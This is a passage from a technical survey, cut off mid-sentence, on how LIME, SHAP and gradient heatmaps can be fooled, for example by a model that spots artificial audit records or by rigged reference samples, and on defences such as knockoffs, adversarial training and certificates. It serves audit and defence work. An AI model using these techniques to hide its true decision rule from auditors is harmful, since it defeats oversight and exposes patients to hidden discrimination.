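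A hypothetical model predicts whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital. Its four inputs are age, years since diagnosis, weekend admission and insurance status. It secretly labels every uninsured patient high risk and everyone else low risk.

To explain a prediction, LIME adds random noise to the patient's values, and SHAP replaces some of them with a reference patient's values. Suppose the patient is 58 and has had diabetes for 35 years, and the reference patient is 30 and was diagnosed two years ago. One of SHAP's mixtures is then a 30-year-old who has had diabetes for 35 years, which is impossible.

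*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a model's owner can exploit the impossible patient records that LIME and SHAP generate to test a model. The owner trains a detector to tell real records from artificial ones. The system then applies the rule the owner wants to hide to records that look real, and a harmless rule, such as calling weekend admissions high risk, to those that look artificial.

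Suppose the detector recognises every mixture. For the Saturday patient, adding the weekend admission to a mixture always changes the model's output from low risk to high, and no other feature does. SHAP therefore gives weekend admission a score of 1 and insurance a score of 0, although the real prediction depended only on insurance.

The trick works less well for another uninsured patient who, like the reference patient, was admitted on a Tuesday. Weekend admission is the same for both, so it scores 0. Suppose the other three features all differ. Every mixture of the two records is low risk and only the patient's complete record is high risk, so whichever of the three features SHAP adds last gets all the credit. Each comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each scores 1/3, and insurance ties for the highest score. Unlike LIME's scores, SHAP's must add up to the difference between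 the prediction and the reference, which makes it hard to hide a feature completely.

Slack and colleagues' secret rules used only race or gender, while the harmless rules used one or two random columns or, for German Credit, loan payments as a share of income. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first. The last column shows how often the system built to fool SHAP still followed the secret rule on real records.

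| Dataset | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Secret rule followed (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

When the attack targeted LIME, the system followed the secret rule on every real record. When it targeted SHAP, the system departed from that rule for a quarter of the real communities in the Communities and Crime dataset. A random harmless rule agrees with the secret one about half the time, so the detector must have misclassified roughly half of the real communities as artificial.

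The attack depends on the detector's accuracy, which Slack and colleagues measured on COMPAS with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The attack mostly failed against LIME until the detector's score reached about 0.8, when it abruptly began to succeed. Against SHAP, it began to work at about 0.45 and grew more effective gradually as the score rose. Changing the explanation methods' settings didn't help. The attack on LIME worked equally well when LIME weighted nearby copies differently, and the attack on SHAP still worked with 5 or 15 reference points instead of 10.

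### How the choice of reference patients shifts SHAP

An attacker can also manipulate SHAP without changing the model. Suppose a simpler model calculates a patient's risk as 10 points, plus 20 for having no insurance and 4 for each earlier admission. An uninsured patient with four earlier admissions has a risk of 46. The table compares a fairly chosen reference group with a rigged one.

| | Honest group | Rigged group |
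|---|---|---|
| Share without insurance | 30% | 60% |
| Average earlier admissions | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average predicted risk | 24 | 24 |
| Patient's score for insurance | 14 | 8 |
| Patient's score for earlier admissions | 8 | 14 |

Insurance scores 20 × (1 − 0.3) = 14 with the honest group but only 20 × (1 − 0.6) = 8 with the rigged group, which moves earlier admissions into first place. Both groups have the same average risk, so an auditor who compared only that average would not detect the manipulation.

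Baniecki and Biecek used a genetic algorithm to manipulate SHAP in this way on heart disease data. The algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines records and keeps the most useful ones. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* that this method ignores correlations between features and can create unrealistic records. In their tests, an auditor's statistical checks consistently detected the manipulation.

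One attack on SHAP uses only real records. A company's model treats two groups differently, and an auditor uses SHAP to find out how much of the difference comes from the sensitive feature. The auditor has the predictions for everyone but, for privacy reasons, sees full records for only 200 people from each group, whom the company chooses.

The company first calculates the score the sensitive feature would get if each candidate were the only reference person. It then favours candidates who make that score small, while keeping the spread of predictions close to the original. Before handing over the records, it runs the auditor's own tests on samples chosen this way and keeps a selection that the tests rarely flag.

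In 46 attacks on non-medical data, the sensitive feature's score fell by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a set of bank customers, and about 50% on Communities and Crime and a set of US census records. The auditor's tests consistently missed the fraud.

The tests were weak because they compared only predictions. In the hospital example, anyone with the full records could see that the rigged group had twice the usual share of uninsured patients. A hospital usually holds those records and can prevent the attack by drawing the reference patients at random itself. Laberge and colleagues note that the standard SHAP software often draws 100 records at random from a larger dataset, so the hospital should give the software the full dataset rather than a file of reference patients prepared by the vendor.

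A random draw doesn't stop the attack by Slack and colleagues, because SHAP still mixes values from different people. The remaining defences try either to make those mixtures harder to recognise or to discard the model's false answers.

### Sampling only realistic patients

*Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares the attack to diesel-car software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The paper's defence uses data generators, which are models trained on real records to produce similar new ones. A generator trained on diabetic patients would rarely produce a 30-year-old with 35 years of diabetes.

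The tests covered three generators on the three non-medical datasets and let the attacker train a detector on the same generators. A defence counted as successful on a record if the sensitive feature came first in the explanation. The best generator, built from random decision trees, made LIME much harder to fool on COMPAS and German Credit. It also helped SHAP, but less. A generator based on a neural network made LIME easier to fool than before, probably because the generator's settings were poor.

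LIME remained vulnerable on the Communities and Crime dataset with every generator. Many of the dataset's 100 features are shares of a total, such as the percentages of different ethnic groups. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the attacker's detector learned that these shares must add up to 100%, but the generators did not. Patient records also contain values that depend on each other. The percentages of the different white blood cells add up to 100, and body mass index follows from height and weight. A hospital could leave such values out of the generator and calculate them afterwards.

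The new sampling also changed LIME's scores considerably for models that were not built to deceive, though it hardly altered SHAP's. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by swapping in values from real records, resisted the attack well without modification.

Another option is to compare each patient only with similar real patients, as Neighborhood SHAP does. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) reports that this method weakens the attack, but says it's unclear how good the explanations are or whether they keep SHAP's mathematical properties. A patient with a rare disease may also have too few similar patients to compare with.

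Using local reference groups as a defence can accidentally hide a feature, just as a rigged reference group does deliberately. If 90% of the patients most like an uninsured patient also lack insurance, the simple risk model's score for insurance falls to 20 × (1 − 0.9) = 2.

CLIME, a version of LIME, lets the user write rules for the artificial records, for instance that nobody can have had diabetes for longer than they have lived. It has also weakened the attack, but Carmichael and Scheirer note that experts must write the rules by hand and that the data must be categorical. A hospital would therefore have to sort creatinine values into bands first. Such rules exclude impossible patients but still allow very unusual ones, which a detector might recognise as artificial.

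### Removing suspicious answers

Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence looks for answers that don't fit the model's normal behaviour. For each artificial record, it finds the 15 most similar real records and checks what the model predicted for them. The record's score is

s = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂),

where d₁ is the distance to the neighbours with the same prediction and d₂ is the distance to those with a different one. Suppose the model calls an artificial uninsured patient low risk, but the nearest real patients are also uninsured and the model called them high risk. If d₂ is 1 and d₁ is 4, the score is 0.2, which suggests that the model switched rules.

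The auditor can use these scores in two ways. One is to compare the scores of artificial records with those of real ones and raise an alarm if the difference is large. The table gives this difference for honest and dishonest models.

| Dataset | LIME, honest | LIME, dishonest | SHAP, honest | SHAP, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
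| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the honest models from the dishonest ones. For LIME, the threshold must be between 0.11 and 0.12, and repeated runs varied by about 0.01, so the apparently perfect detection leaves no safety margin. An auditor examining a new hospital model would also have no honest version of it to use in setting the threshold.

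The auditor can also discard artificial records with low scores and draw new ones until there are enough to produce an explanation. On COMPAS, the attack on LIME with two harmless features cut the correlation between the explanation's ranking and the features the model actually used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the defence restored it to 0.31. On Communities and Crime, the defence failed to return the sensitive feature to first place under one of the attacks on LIME.

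The method needs real records that the vendor didn't use for training, though a tenth of the COMPAS data worked almost as well as all of it. It also needs many queries, which can be expensive and can alert the vendor. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people so the vendor can't spot a long run of near-identical records. They didn't test a vendor who cheats only occasionally.

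Their secret rules each used a single feature, so similar people usually got the same prediction. A real risk model combines many features, and a small change in a blood test result can rightly change its prediction. The method might then discard genuine predictions, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with clinical models.

### Knockoffs

Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, replace the reference patients with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a record that a program generates without using the outcome. Knockoffs are built so that swapping any set of features between them and the originals leaves the overall statistical pattern of the data unchanged, so SHAP can mix a patient's values with those of the patient's knockoff without creating an unrealistic person.

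This property also saves a lot of computing. The most rigorous way to sample realistically is to work out how the missing features vary given the known ones, separately for every possible set of known features. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ such sets, about a million. Knockoffs need only one generator, which can produce all the copies in advance.

On the German Credit dataset, Blesch and colleagues repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues with 99 test applicants and ten knockoffs for each. Standard SHAP ranked the harmless feature first. With knockoffs, SHAP ranked gender, the true basis for the model's decisions, first for most applicants.

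They also simulated data with four equally correlated features and ran the attack 500 times at each level of correlation. This test used SAGE, a relative of SHAP that scores features for the whole model. The attack on standard SAGE succeeded once the correlation reached 0.5, because mixing the values of strongly correlated features produces fake records that are easier to detect. With knockoffs, the sensitive feature ranked first at every level of correlation.

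Blesch and colleagues then trained the attacker's detector on knockoffs, as an adaptive attacker would. With a cautious detector, the model applied the secret rule to real applicants, but SHAP exposed the rule. A detector that labelled more records as artificial hid the rule better, but caused the model to apply the harmless rule to many real applicants. The researchers conclude that a model can pass such an audit only by being fair.

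That conclusion holds for perfect knockoffs. The German Credit knockoffs came from a series of regressions that assume numerical features have bell-shaped distributions, which many clinical measurements don't. An attacker with a better model of the patient population than the auditor's might still tell the knockoffs from real patients. A vendor with data from fifty hospitals could have that advantage over a single hospital.

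Knockoffs also tend to make SHAP scores too small. When SHAP treats a patient's blood pressure as unknown, the value that replaces it should depend only on the known features. But the program that generates knockoffs uses the patient's whole record, including the blood pressure, so the replacement values vary too little.

### SHLIME

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's gradual decline against strong ones. On COMPAS, the only dataset they used, SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually.

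The detectors in this test were built to fool either LIME or SHAP, not SHLIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result and leave building a detector for SHLIME to future work.

Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores is also a poor defence. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the attack changed race's LIME score from −0.42 to 0. Multiplying 0 by any SHAP score gives 0, so an attacker who completely fools LIME has fooled SHLIME too. The product also loses the direction of an effect, since two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Putting the scores on the same scale and keeping the larger would force the attacker to fool both methods. Averaging, the general defence described earlier, would at least halve a false score.

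### Credit for features the model never uses

Realistic sampling changes what a SHAP score means. Suppose a model uses only insurance status, not postcode, and gives uninsured patients a risk of 1 and everyone else 0. In the whole population, 30% of patients are uninsured, but in one uninsured patient's postcode the figure is 80%.

Standard SHAP gives insurance a score of 0.7 and the postcode 0. With realistic sampling, knowing only the postcode raises the expected risk from 0.3 to 0.8, while knowing the insurance status raises it to 1. Averaging over the two orders in which SHAP can add the features gives

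postcode: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.3) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

insurance: ½ × [(1 − 0.3) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.45.

A doctor would wrongly conclude that the model considers where the patient lives. But crediting a feature the model doesn't use directly can also be useful. If a model uses postcode as a stand-in for insurance, standard SHAP gives insurance a score of 0, whereas SHAP with realistic samples gives it some credit. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* warns that unrealistic samples can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature.

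Blesch and colleagues warn that adding correlated features to a model could make a sensitive feature look less important. To exploit this, a vendor could add two columns that always match insurance status. Realistic sampling would then split the 0.7 equally among the three columns, giving each about 0.23. Adding up the scores of closely related features would restore the 0.7.

Auditors may still need unrealistic patients for some questions. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, a small overall SHAP score proves that a model can do without a feature if the calculation draws every feature independently. But independent draws produce impossible patients that a manipulated model can recognise. An auditor might therefore calculate scores with both realistic and independently drawn patients and investigate any feature whose two scores differ greatly, although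 correlated features will produce some differences even in a model that hasn't been manipulated.

Other attacks can still work despite better sampling. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024) describes three attacks that rearrange a model's outputs while keeping the averages in the Shapley formula the same. Exact Shapley values can't reveal the change, and the paper argues that an attacker can build such an attack whatever sampling the method uses. Practical versions of SHAP only estimate Shapley values, and they detected some of the attacks in the paper's tests.

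### Catching a provider who lies about its reasons

A patient or an outside doctor usually can't run SHAP on a hospital's model and sees only a decision and the reason given for it. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a model operator who lies about that reason to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that a single explanation can never expose such a lie, because the operator can always invent a harmless rule that leads to the same decision.

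A provider can hide the use of a forbidden feature in a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The provider takes the path that a person followed through the tree, deletes every question about the forbidden feature, and joins up the rest. Everything left in the explanation is true of that person, but the provider invents a new rule for each person, and those rules may contradict one another.

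A user can find such a contradiction by submitting two records that differ only in the forbidden feature. If the decisions differ, the model must be using that feature. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often the decisions differ for 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset. They took 50 applicants and replaced the sensitive values of each with those of the other 49.

If a share p of the pairs get different decisions, the chance of seeing no difference in n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many pairs are needed to bring that chance down to 1% or 0.1%.

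| Feature changed | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

Le Merrer and Trédan report that 99% confidence requires 160 to 2,555 pairs, but the formula gives those numbers for 99.9%. They also seem to have switched the figures for employment and age. Either way, a single patient can't realistically submit hundreds of invented records, but a hospital with a test connection to the model could do so in minutes.

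The differences were rare because these networks relied only slightly on the sensitive features. An auditor would almost immediately catch a model that decides on insurance alone, and the detector described by Slack and colleagues wouldn't reliably hide it. For example, the secret rule might rate an uninsured patient admitted on a Tuesday as high risk. If the auditor changes only the insurance status, the rating changes to low risk whether the detector classifies the altered record as real, so that the secret rule applies, or as artificial, so that the harmless rule does.

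This test is simpler than any of the repairs to SHAP and LIME, and a hospital can run it on its own records for every feature that the model isn't supposed to use. It misses a model that uses the postcode in place of insurance, and finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. The provider can also block the test by limiting the number of queries, so the purchase contract should give the hospital the right to run several thousand.

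## Training the model so that its explanations are harder to move

A developer can also train the model so that small changes to the input barely affect its explanations. Because this changes the model itself, a hospital that buys a finished system has to ask the vendor to do it. The training protects against people who alter scans or records, but not against a vendor who wants false explanations, since that vendor can leave it out.

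### Why a gradient explanation moves

A gradient explanation is a list of slopes. If the model's output surface bends sharply, a short step leads to a point where the slopes are quite different. The Hessian H, a table of second derivatives, measures this bending. Its entry for features i and j gives the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j increases. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, write the relation for a small change Δx in the input as

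change in gradient ≈ H Δx.

Suppose a model calculates a risk score from two rescaled laboratory values as f = x₁ + 25x₂², and its explanation is the gradient, (1, 50x₂). The only non-zero entry in the Hessian is the 50 for the second value. A patient with the values (1, 0) has a score of 1 and the explanation (1, 0), so only the first value seems to matter. An attacker lowers the first value by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04. The score is still 0.96 + 0.04 = 1, but the second entry of the explanation rises by 50 × 0.04 = 2. The explanation is now (1, 2), which makes the second value look twice as important as the first. If the formula had 1 in place of 25, the same change would give (1, 0.08), and the first value would still look much more important.

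*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) turns this relation into an upper limit. It defines the size of the Hessian as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If that size never exceeds H\*, the gradient can't change by more than H\* times the length of the path from the original input to the altered one. In the example, the limit is 50 × 0.057 ≈ 2.8, and the actual change was 2.

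Networks with ReLU units differ a little because their surface is made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps at the edges between them. Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate this with two units that respond to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Along a path where the output stays constant, the gradient jumps from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 0) and then to (0.71, −0.71), so the second feature's influence disappears and then returns with the opposite sign.

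### Flattening the surface

Dombrowski and colleagues derive three remedies, all of which shrink the Hessian. They replace ReLU with softplus, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz)), which rounds off ReLU's corner. Its second derivative never exceeds β/4, so a lower β means a gentler bend. They also use weight decay, a standard technique that pulls the network's weights towards zero during training, because the limit on the Hessian grows with the size of the weights. Finally, they add the Hessian to what the training minimises:

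prediction error + ζ × Σ ‖H(x)‖²

The sum runs over the training images, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the Hessian exactly would take one pass through the network for every input value, or about 150,000 passes for a 224 × 224 colour image. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate its norm from how the gradient changes along a few random directions in input space.

The remedies were tested with a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny everyday photographs. The test added random noise to each image, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and measured the correlation between the explanations before and after. Only the second row of the table uses weight decay.

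| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of explanations | Size of Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with ReLU | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| Weight decay | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.6% | 0.61 | 59 |
| Softplus, β = 10, moderate Hessian penalty | 85.6% | 0.84 | 8 |
| Softplus, β = 10, strongest Hessian penalty | 80.1% | 0.94 | 0.4 |

A moderate Hessian penalty made the explanations far more stable with almost no loss of accuracy. Combining all three remedies also raised the correlation for other explanation methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

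However, random noise is a weaker test than a deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for the direction in which the surface bends most. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if the surface bent in only one direction, a random step would typically change the gradient about 1/55 as much as the worst step of the same length. The table shows that explanations became more stable under random noise, but not how well they would resist an attack.

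### Training on altered copies

Tang and colleagues' method, ATEX, avoids second derivatives. It trains a new model to imitate the existing one. For each training image, it takes a short step along the direction of the explanation, then a random step at right angles to it, and requires the prediction to stay the same after the sideways step. If no sideways step changes the output, the gradient has to keep its original direction. In the laboratory example, where the explanation was (1, 0), ATEX would teach the model to ignore small changes in the second value, which removes the bend.

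Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with softplus alone and with a direct penalty on changes in the explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ATEX kept 70% of the top-ranked pixels at the top under the strongest untargeted attack, compared with 69% for the direct penalty and 48% for softplus alone. ATEX's main advantage over the direct penalty was speed, at 1.2 seconds per batch of images instead of 6.1.

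Robust attribution regularisation (RAR) trains on the worst altered copy it can find instead of a random one. For each image x, it searches within the budget for a harmful copy x′ and then minimises

(prediction error on x′) + λ × d(g(x), g(x′)),

where d is the distance between the two explanations and λ sets its weight. Its inventors designed it for Integrated Gradients, but the same formula works with any explanation that the training can differentiate.

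Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first part of this formula. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it on the altered images with their correct labels. This method doesn't use the explanations, so there is no obvious reason why it should protect them.

### Ordinary adversarial training against dedicated defences

Adversarial training protected explanations very well in the largest comparison so far, *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three ordinary versions: PGD-AT, the basic one; TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against resistance to attack; and MART, which gives extra weight to images that the model gets wrong. They also built a version of each that takes the explanation into account (X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART). They compared these six with RAR,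 ATEX and CRC, the last of which penalises differences between the explanation of an image and that of a randomly altered copy.

All the tests used the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a small network called ResNet20, and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The adaptive attacker knew the network's weights and could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Hahnemann and colleagues trained 435 models, and repeating the work would take about 16,320 hours on a high-end graphics card.

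The values in the table are percentages. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images whose heatmap came close to the attacker's target, which was a square. Hahnemann and colleagues trained RAR and the X versions separately for each attack, so each has two clean accuracies, the first for the model trained for the prediction-preserving attack and the second for the model trained for the dual attack.

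| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate, prediction-preserving | Fooling rate, dual | Accuracy under dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 0 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 35.1 |
| TRADES | 79.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 31.5 |
| MART | 74.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 38.0 |
| ATEX | 87.8 | 30.8 | 22.2 | 3.7 |
| CRC | 77.2 | 38.4 | 31.1 | 1.3 |
| RAR | 87.1 / 82.1 | 98.3 | 0 | 28.5 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0 / 77.8 | 99.9 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
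| X-TRADES | 88.1 / 81.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 29.2 |
| X-MART | 83.5 / 80.4 | 69.2 | 0 | 29.5 |

Ordinary adversarial training prevented almost all targeted false heatmaps, while ATEX and CRC let through between a fifth and two fifths of them. Adversarial training did equally well against untargeted attacks that preserve the prediction. These attacks changed the heatmaps of undefended models by a mean squared difference of 0.33, but those of adversarially trained models by only about 0.02.

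RAR, X-PGD-AT and X-MART failed to protect models against the prediction-preserving attack, even though the models had been trained on it. Hahnemann and colleagues say their search for good settings didn't give satisfying results in these cases, so better settings might help.

X-TRADES is the exception to the conclusion that dedicated training isn't worth the effort. It cut the fooling rate to 0.2% and lost only about 4 points of clean accuracy, compared with 12 to 17 points for ordinary adversarial training. But it protects only the explanation. When the attacker also targeted the prediction, the model's accuracy fell to 3%.

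The protection extended to attacks the developer had not prepared for. Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model only for attacks on its predictions, but it kept the heatmaps fairly stable under all five types of attack that involve explanations: the explanation-preserving attack, and the targeted and untargeted forms of the prediction-preserving and dual attacks. The choice of target also made little difference. Hahnemann and colleagues trained the explanation-aware versions against a heatmap covering the left half of the image and attacked them with one covering the right half, and vice versa, and the fooling rate never exceeded 1%.

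Predictions remained much more vulnerable than explanations. Under an attack designed to change the prediction but preserve the explanation, the three ordinary versions classified only 31% to 38% of images correctly, and their heatmaps barely changed. An attacker could therefore still produce a wrong finding with a normal-looking heatmap for more than six in ten images.

Hahnemann and colleagues estimate that the existing techniques lower clean accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. Even with TRADES, the most accurate of the ordinary versions, the model misclassified 20 clean images in 100 instead of 8. Patients would face these extra errors every day, even at a hospital that nobody attacks.

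One round of ordinary adversarial training took about 95 seconds, compared with roughly 600 for the explanation-aware versions, because every step of the simulated attack also has to compute the explanation. ATEX took 757 seconds per round, since its code couldn't divide the work between two graphics cards. It also ran for 200 rounds instead of ten, so the full training takes about 42 hours, compared with 16 minutes for ordinary adversarial training.

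### A model that gives every patient the same explanation

The second term of RAR's formula compares an image's explanation only with that of its altered copy, so a model can reduce the term to zero by giving every image the same explanation.

Hahnemann and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a term that keeps the new model's explanations close to those of the original model. RAR didn't have the problem in their tests, since attacks still moved its heatmaps a long way, but nothing in its formula prevents it.

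The extra term also preserves heatmaps that were misleading from the start. Using regions marked by radiologists would avoid this, but these are rarely available. Hahnemann and colleagues also object that using them could force the model to reason in human categories.

Retraining can change the heatmaps considerably even when they don't all become the same. On untouched images, the average correlation between the original and the retrained model's heatmaps was 0.71 to 0.78 for ordinary adversarial training, but only 0.34 for CRC. Radiologists used to the old heatmaps would need to see the new ones before the model goes into use.

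### Would this work on medical images?

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on medical images. Hahnemann and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger datasets and networks, but they tested only one small network, one explanation method and images of 32 × 32 pixels. A 224 × 224 scan has 49 times as many pixels, so training would take far more computation.

The choice of explanation method may matter most. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the plain gradient of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Ordinary adversarial training hardly helped, as 57.3% of the top quarter of pixels stayed there after the attack on the ordinary network and 58.5% on the adversarially trained one. A version of adversarial training that used attacks against the explanation raised that share above 80%.

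These results seem to contradict those of Hahnemann and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways. Levine and colleagues allowed a much larger change to each image. The choice of explanation method may also matter, because Grad-CAM relies partly on the patterns that the network detects in its last convolutional layer, which adversarial training may keep stable, while the plain gradient depends entirely on slopes, which such training doesn't control directly. This is a guess, and testing both methods on the same networks would settle it.

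*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) calculates how far the gradient could move for each pixel in PneumoniaMNIST, a set of children's chest X-rays shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The average range was 10.2 for an ordinary network and 0.026 for one trained to give provably stable predictions. That supports the idea that protecting predictions also protects explanations. But this training can make the gradient smaller everywhere, which narrows the range without making the displayed heatmap more stable. The real improvement is therefore probably smaller than the roughly 400-fold reduction suggests.

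Levy and colleagues broke medical defences that included an ensemble of adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training on scans also needs testing against an adaptive attacker.

A developer could start with ordinary adversarial training, because it takes the least computation and also protects predictions, at least partly. The developer should then measure the loss of clean accuracy for each disease separately, because an average can hide a large loss on a rare one.

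Claims of robustness in medical papers don't always refer to attacks. *Med-CAM* (2026) trains a network to mark the smallest part of a brain MRI or retinal image that supports the diagnosis. Its "robustness" term requires the diagnosis to stay the same when random content replaces everything outside the marked part. This usefully checks that the marked part matters, but it doesn't show that the marking would stay the same if someone deliberately changed the image.

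### Certificates from intervals

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed. A certificate proves that every attack within a stated limit will fail, including those nobody has invented yet.

Wicker and colleagues calculate certificates by feeding the network an interval for each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, instead of a single value. They work out the lowest and highest values each unit could take, layer by layer, and then do the same for the backward calculation that produces the gradient. This gives a range for each pixel's gradient that must contain its value for every altered image within the budget.

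In the laboratory example, the first entry of the gradient is always 1 and the second is 50x₂. If an attacker can change x₂ by at most 0.01, the second entry stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first value is certified to remain the more important. If the attacker can change x₂ by up to 0.04, the second entry can range from −2 to 2, and there is no certificate.

The calculation takes only about as long as four ordinary predictions, but the ranges are wider than necessary, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network resisted the attacks that Wicker and colleagues tried, yet they couldn't certify its explanations. To get useful certificates, they had to add the width of the ranges to the training loss, which pushes the network towards a linear model.

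In the medical tests, a certificate guaranteed that the gradient could not come within a set distance of a false target, a small square near a corner of the image. The guarantee held for changes of up to 0.025 of the pixel range, or about 6 of 255 grey levels, to every pixel. The training reduced accuracy by 3% on the chest X-rays, 5% on skin lesions and 20% on blood cells. For the blood cells, the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%.

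A certificate against a square in the corner doesn't rule out other false heatmaps, such as one that highlights the wrong lung. The defender can use the same ranges to check any number of false heatmaps, or to bound how far the gradient can move in any direction. Either way, the guarantee applies only to the plain gradient. Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME would need their own calculations.

The networks were also tiny compared with clinical models, with only two convolutional layers. The method can't yet handle pooling or batch normalisation, two components of the ResNet and DenseNet models common in chest X-ray research. For a larger network such as VGG16, the ranges become too wide to certify anything.

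### Certificates from random noise

Levine and colleagues obtain certificates for full-size images by modifying SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. For each copy, they give the highest-ranked pixels (the top 10%, for example) a score of 1 and the rest 0. A pixel's average is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked near the top. A small change to the image alters the mix of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change this share by much.

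Let ρ be the attacker's budget and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A pixel with average z is sure to stay ahead of any pixel whose average is at most

L(z) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − 2ρ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose ρ is 0.03, σ is 0.1 and a pixel ranks near the top in 90% of the copies. L(0.9) is then 0.75, so a pixel that does so in 40% of the copies can't overtake it, but one at 80% might. To guarantee that eight of the top ten pixels stay in the top ten, it is enough to check that the twelfth can't overtake the eighth.

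These shares are estimates, so the formula has to allow for sampling error. With the 50 copies that SmoothGrad's inventors suggest, the allowance on a full-size image is so large that the certificate is useless. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which would take about 80 seconds per scan at a hundredth of a second each. With that many copies, the allowance lowers the safe level in the example from 0.75 to 0.67. The guarantee still holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

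The guarantee covered only extremely small changes. Levine and colleagues set ρ to 0.03 on ImageNet photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This limits the Euclidean size of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. Changing 59 of the image's 150,528 colour values by one level out of 255 would exceed the limit. Changing every value by 8/255, the amount allowed in the CIFAR-10 comparison, would be about 400 times the limit.

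The certificate has some advantages over the interval method. It works with a network of any design and with any explanation method whose scores lie between 0 and 1, so in principle it could cover a smoothed version of Grad-CAM. The smoothed heatmaps also seem to resist larger changes than the certificate guarantees. In tests on CIFAR-10, they were more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad, although another variant that averages squared gradients was about as robust.

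A radiologist can't tell from a certified overlap of 80% which pixels to trust. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this by giving each pixel in the explanation its own label. If a large enough majority of the noisy copies agree on a pixel's label, no change to the image up to a certain size can alter it. The resulting map of certified pixels could appear beside the heatmap.

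None of these certificates for explanations guarantees that the prediction is right, so a defender needs a separate certificate for the prediction with at least as large a budget.

Wicker and colleagues also certify explanations against tampering with the model. In their medical tests, the guarantee covered changes of up to 2.5% to each weight. They note that there will always be a model outside this range that gives a false gradient, so the certificate covers minor tampering with a model file but not retraining by the vendor.

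## Checking the model and the software that produces the explanation

An attacker who can retrain the network can make its heatmaps false even when every scan arrives untouched and correctly signed. A certificate doesn't prevent this because it covers only small changes. The attacker might be a dishonest vendor, an insider, or whoever supplied the pretrained network that the vendor built on.

### How an altered model passes an accuracy test

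Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took finished networks and trained them a little further, which is known as fine-tuning. The extra training minimised

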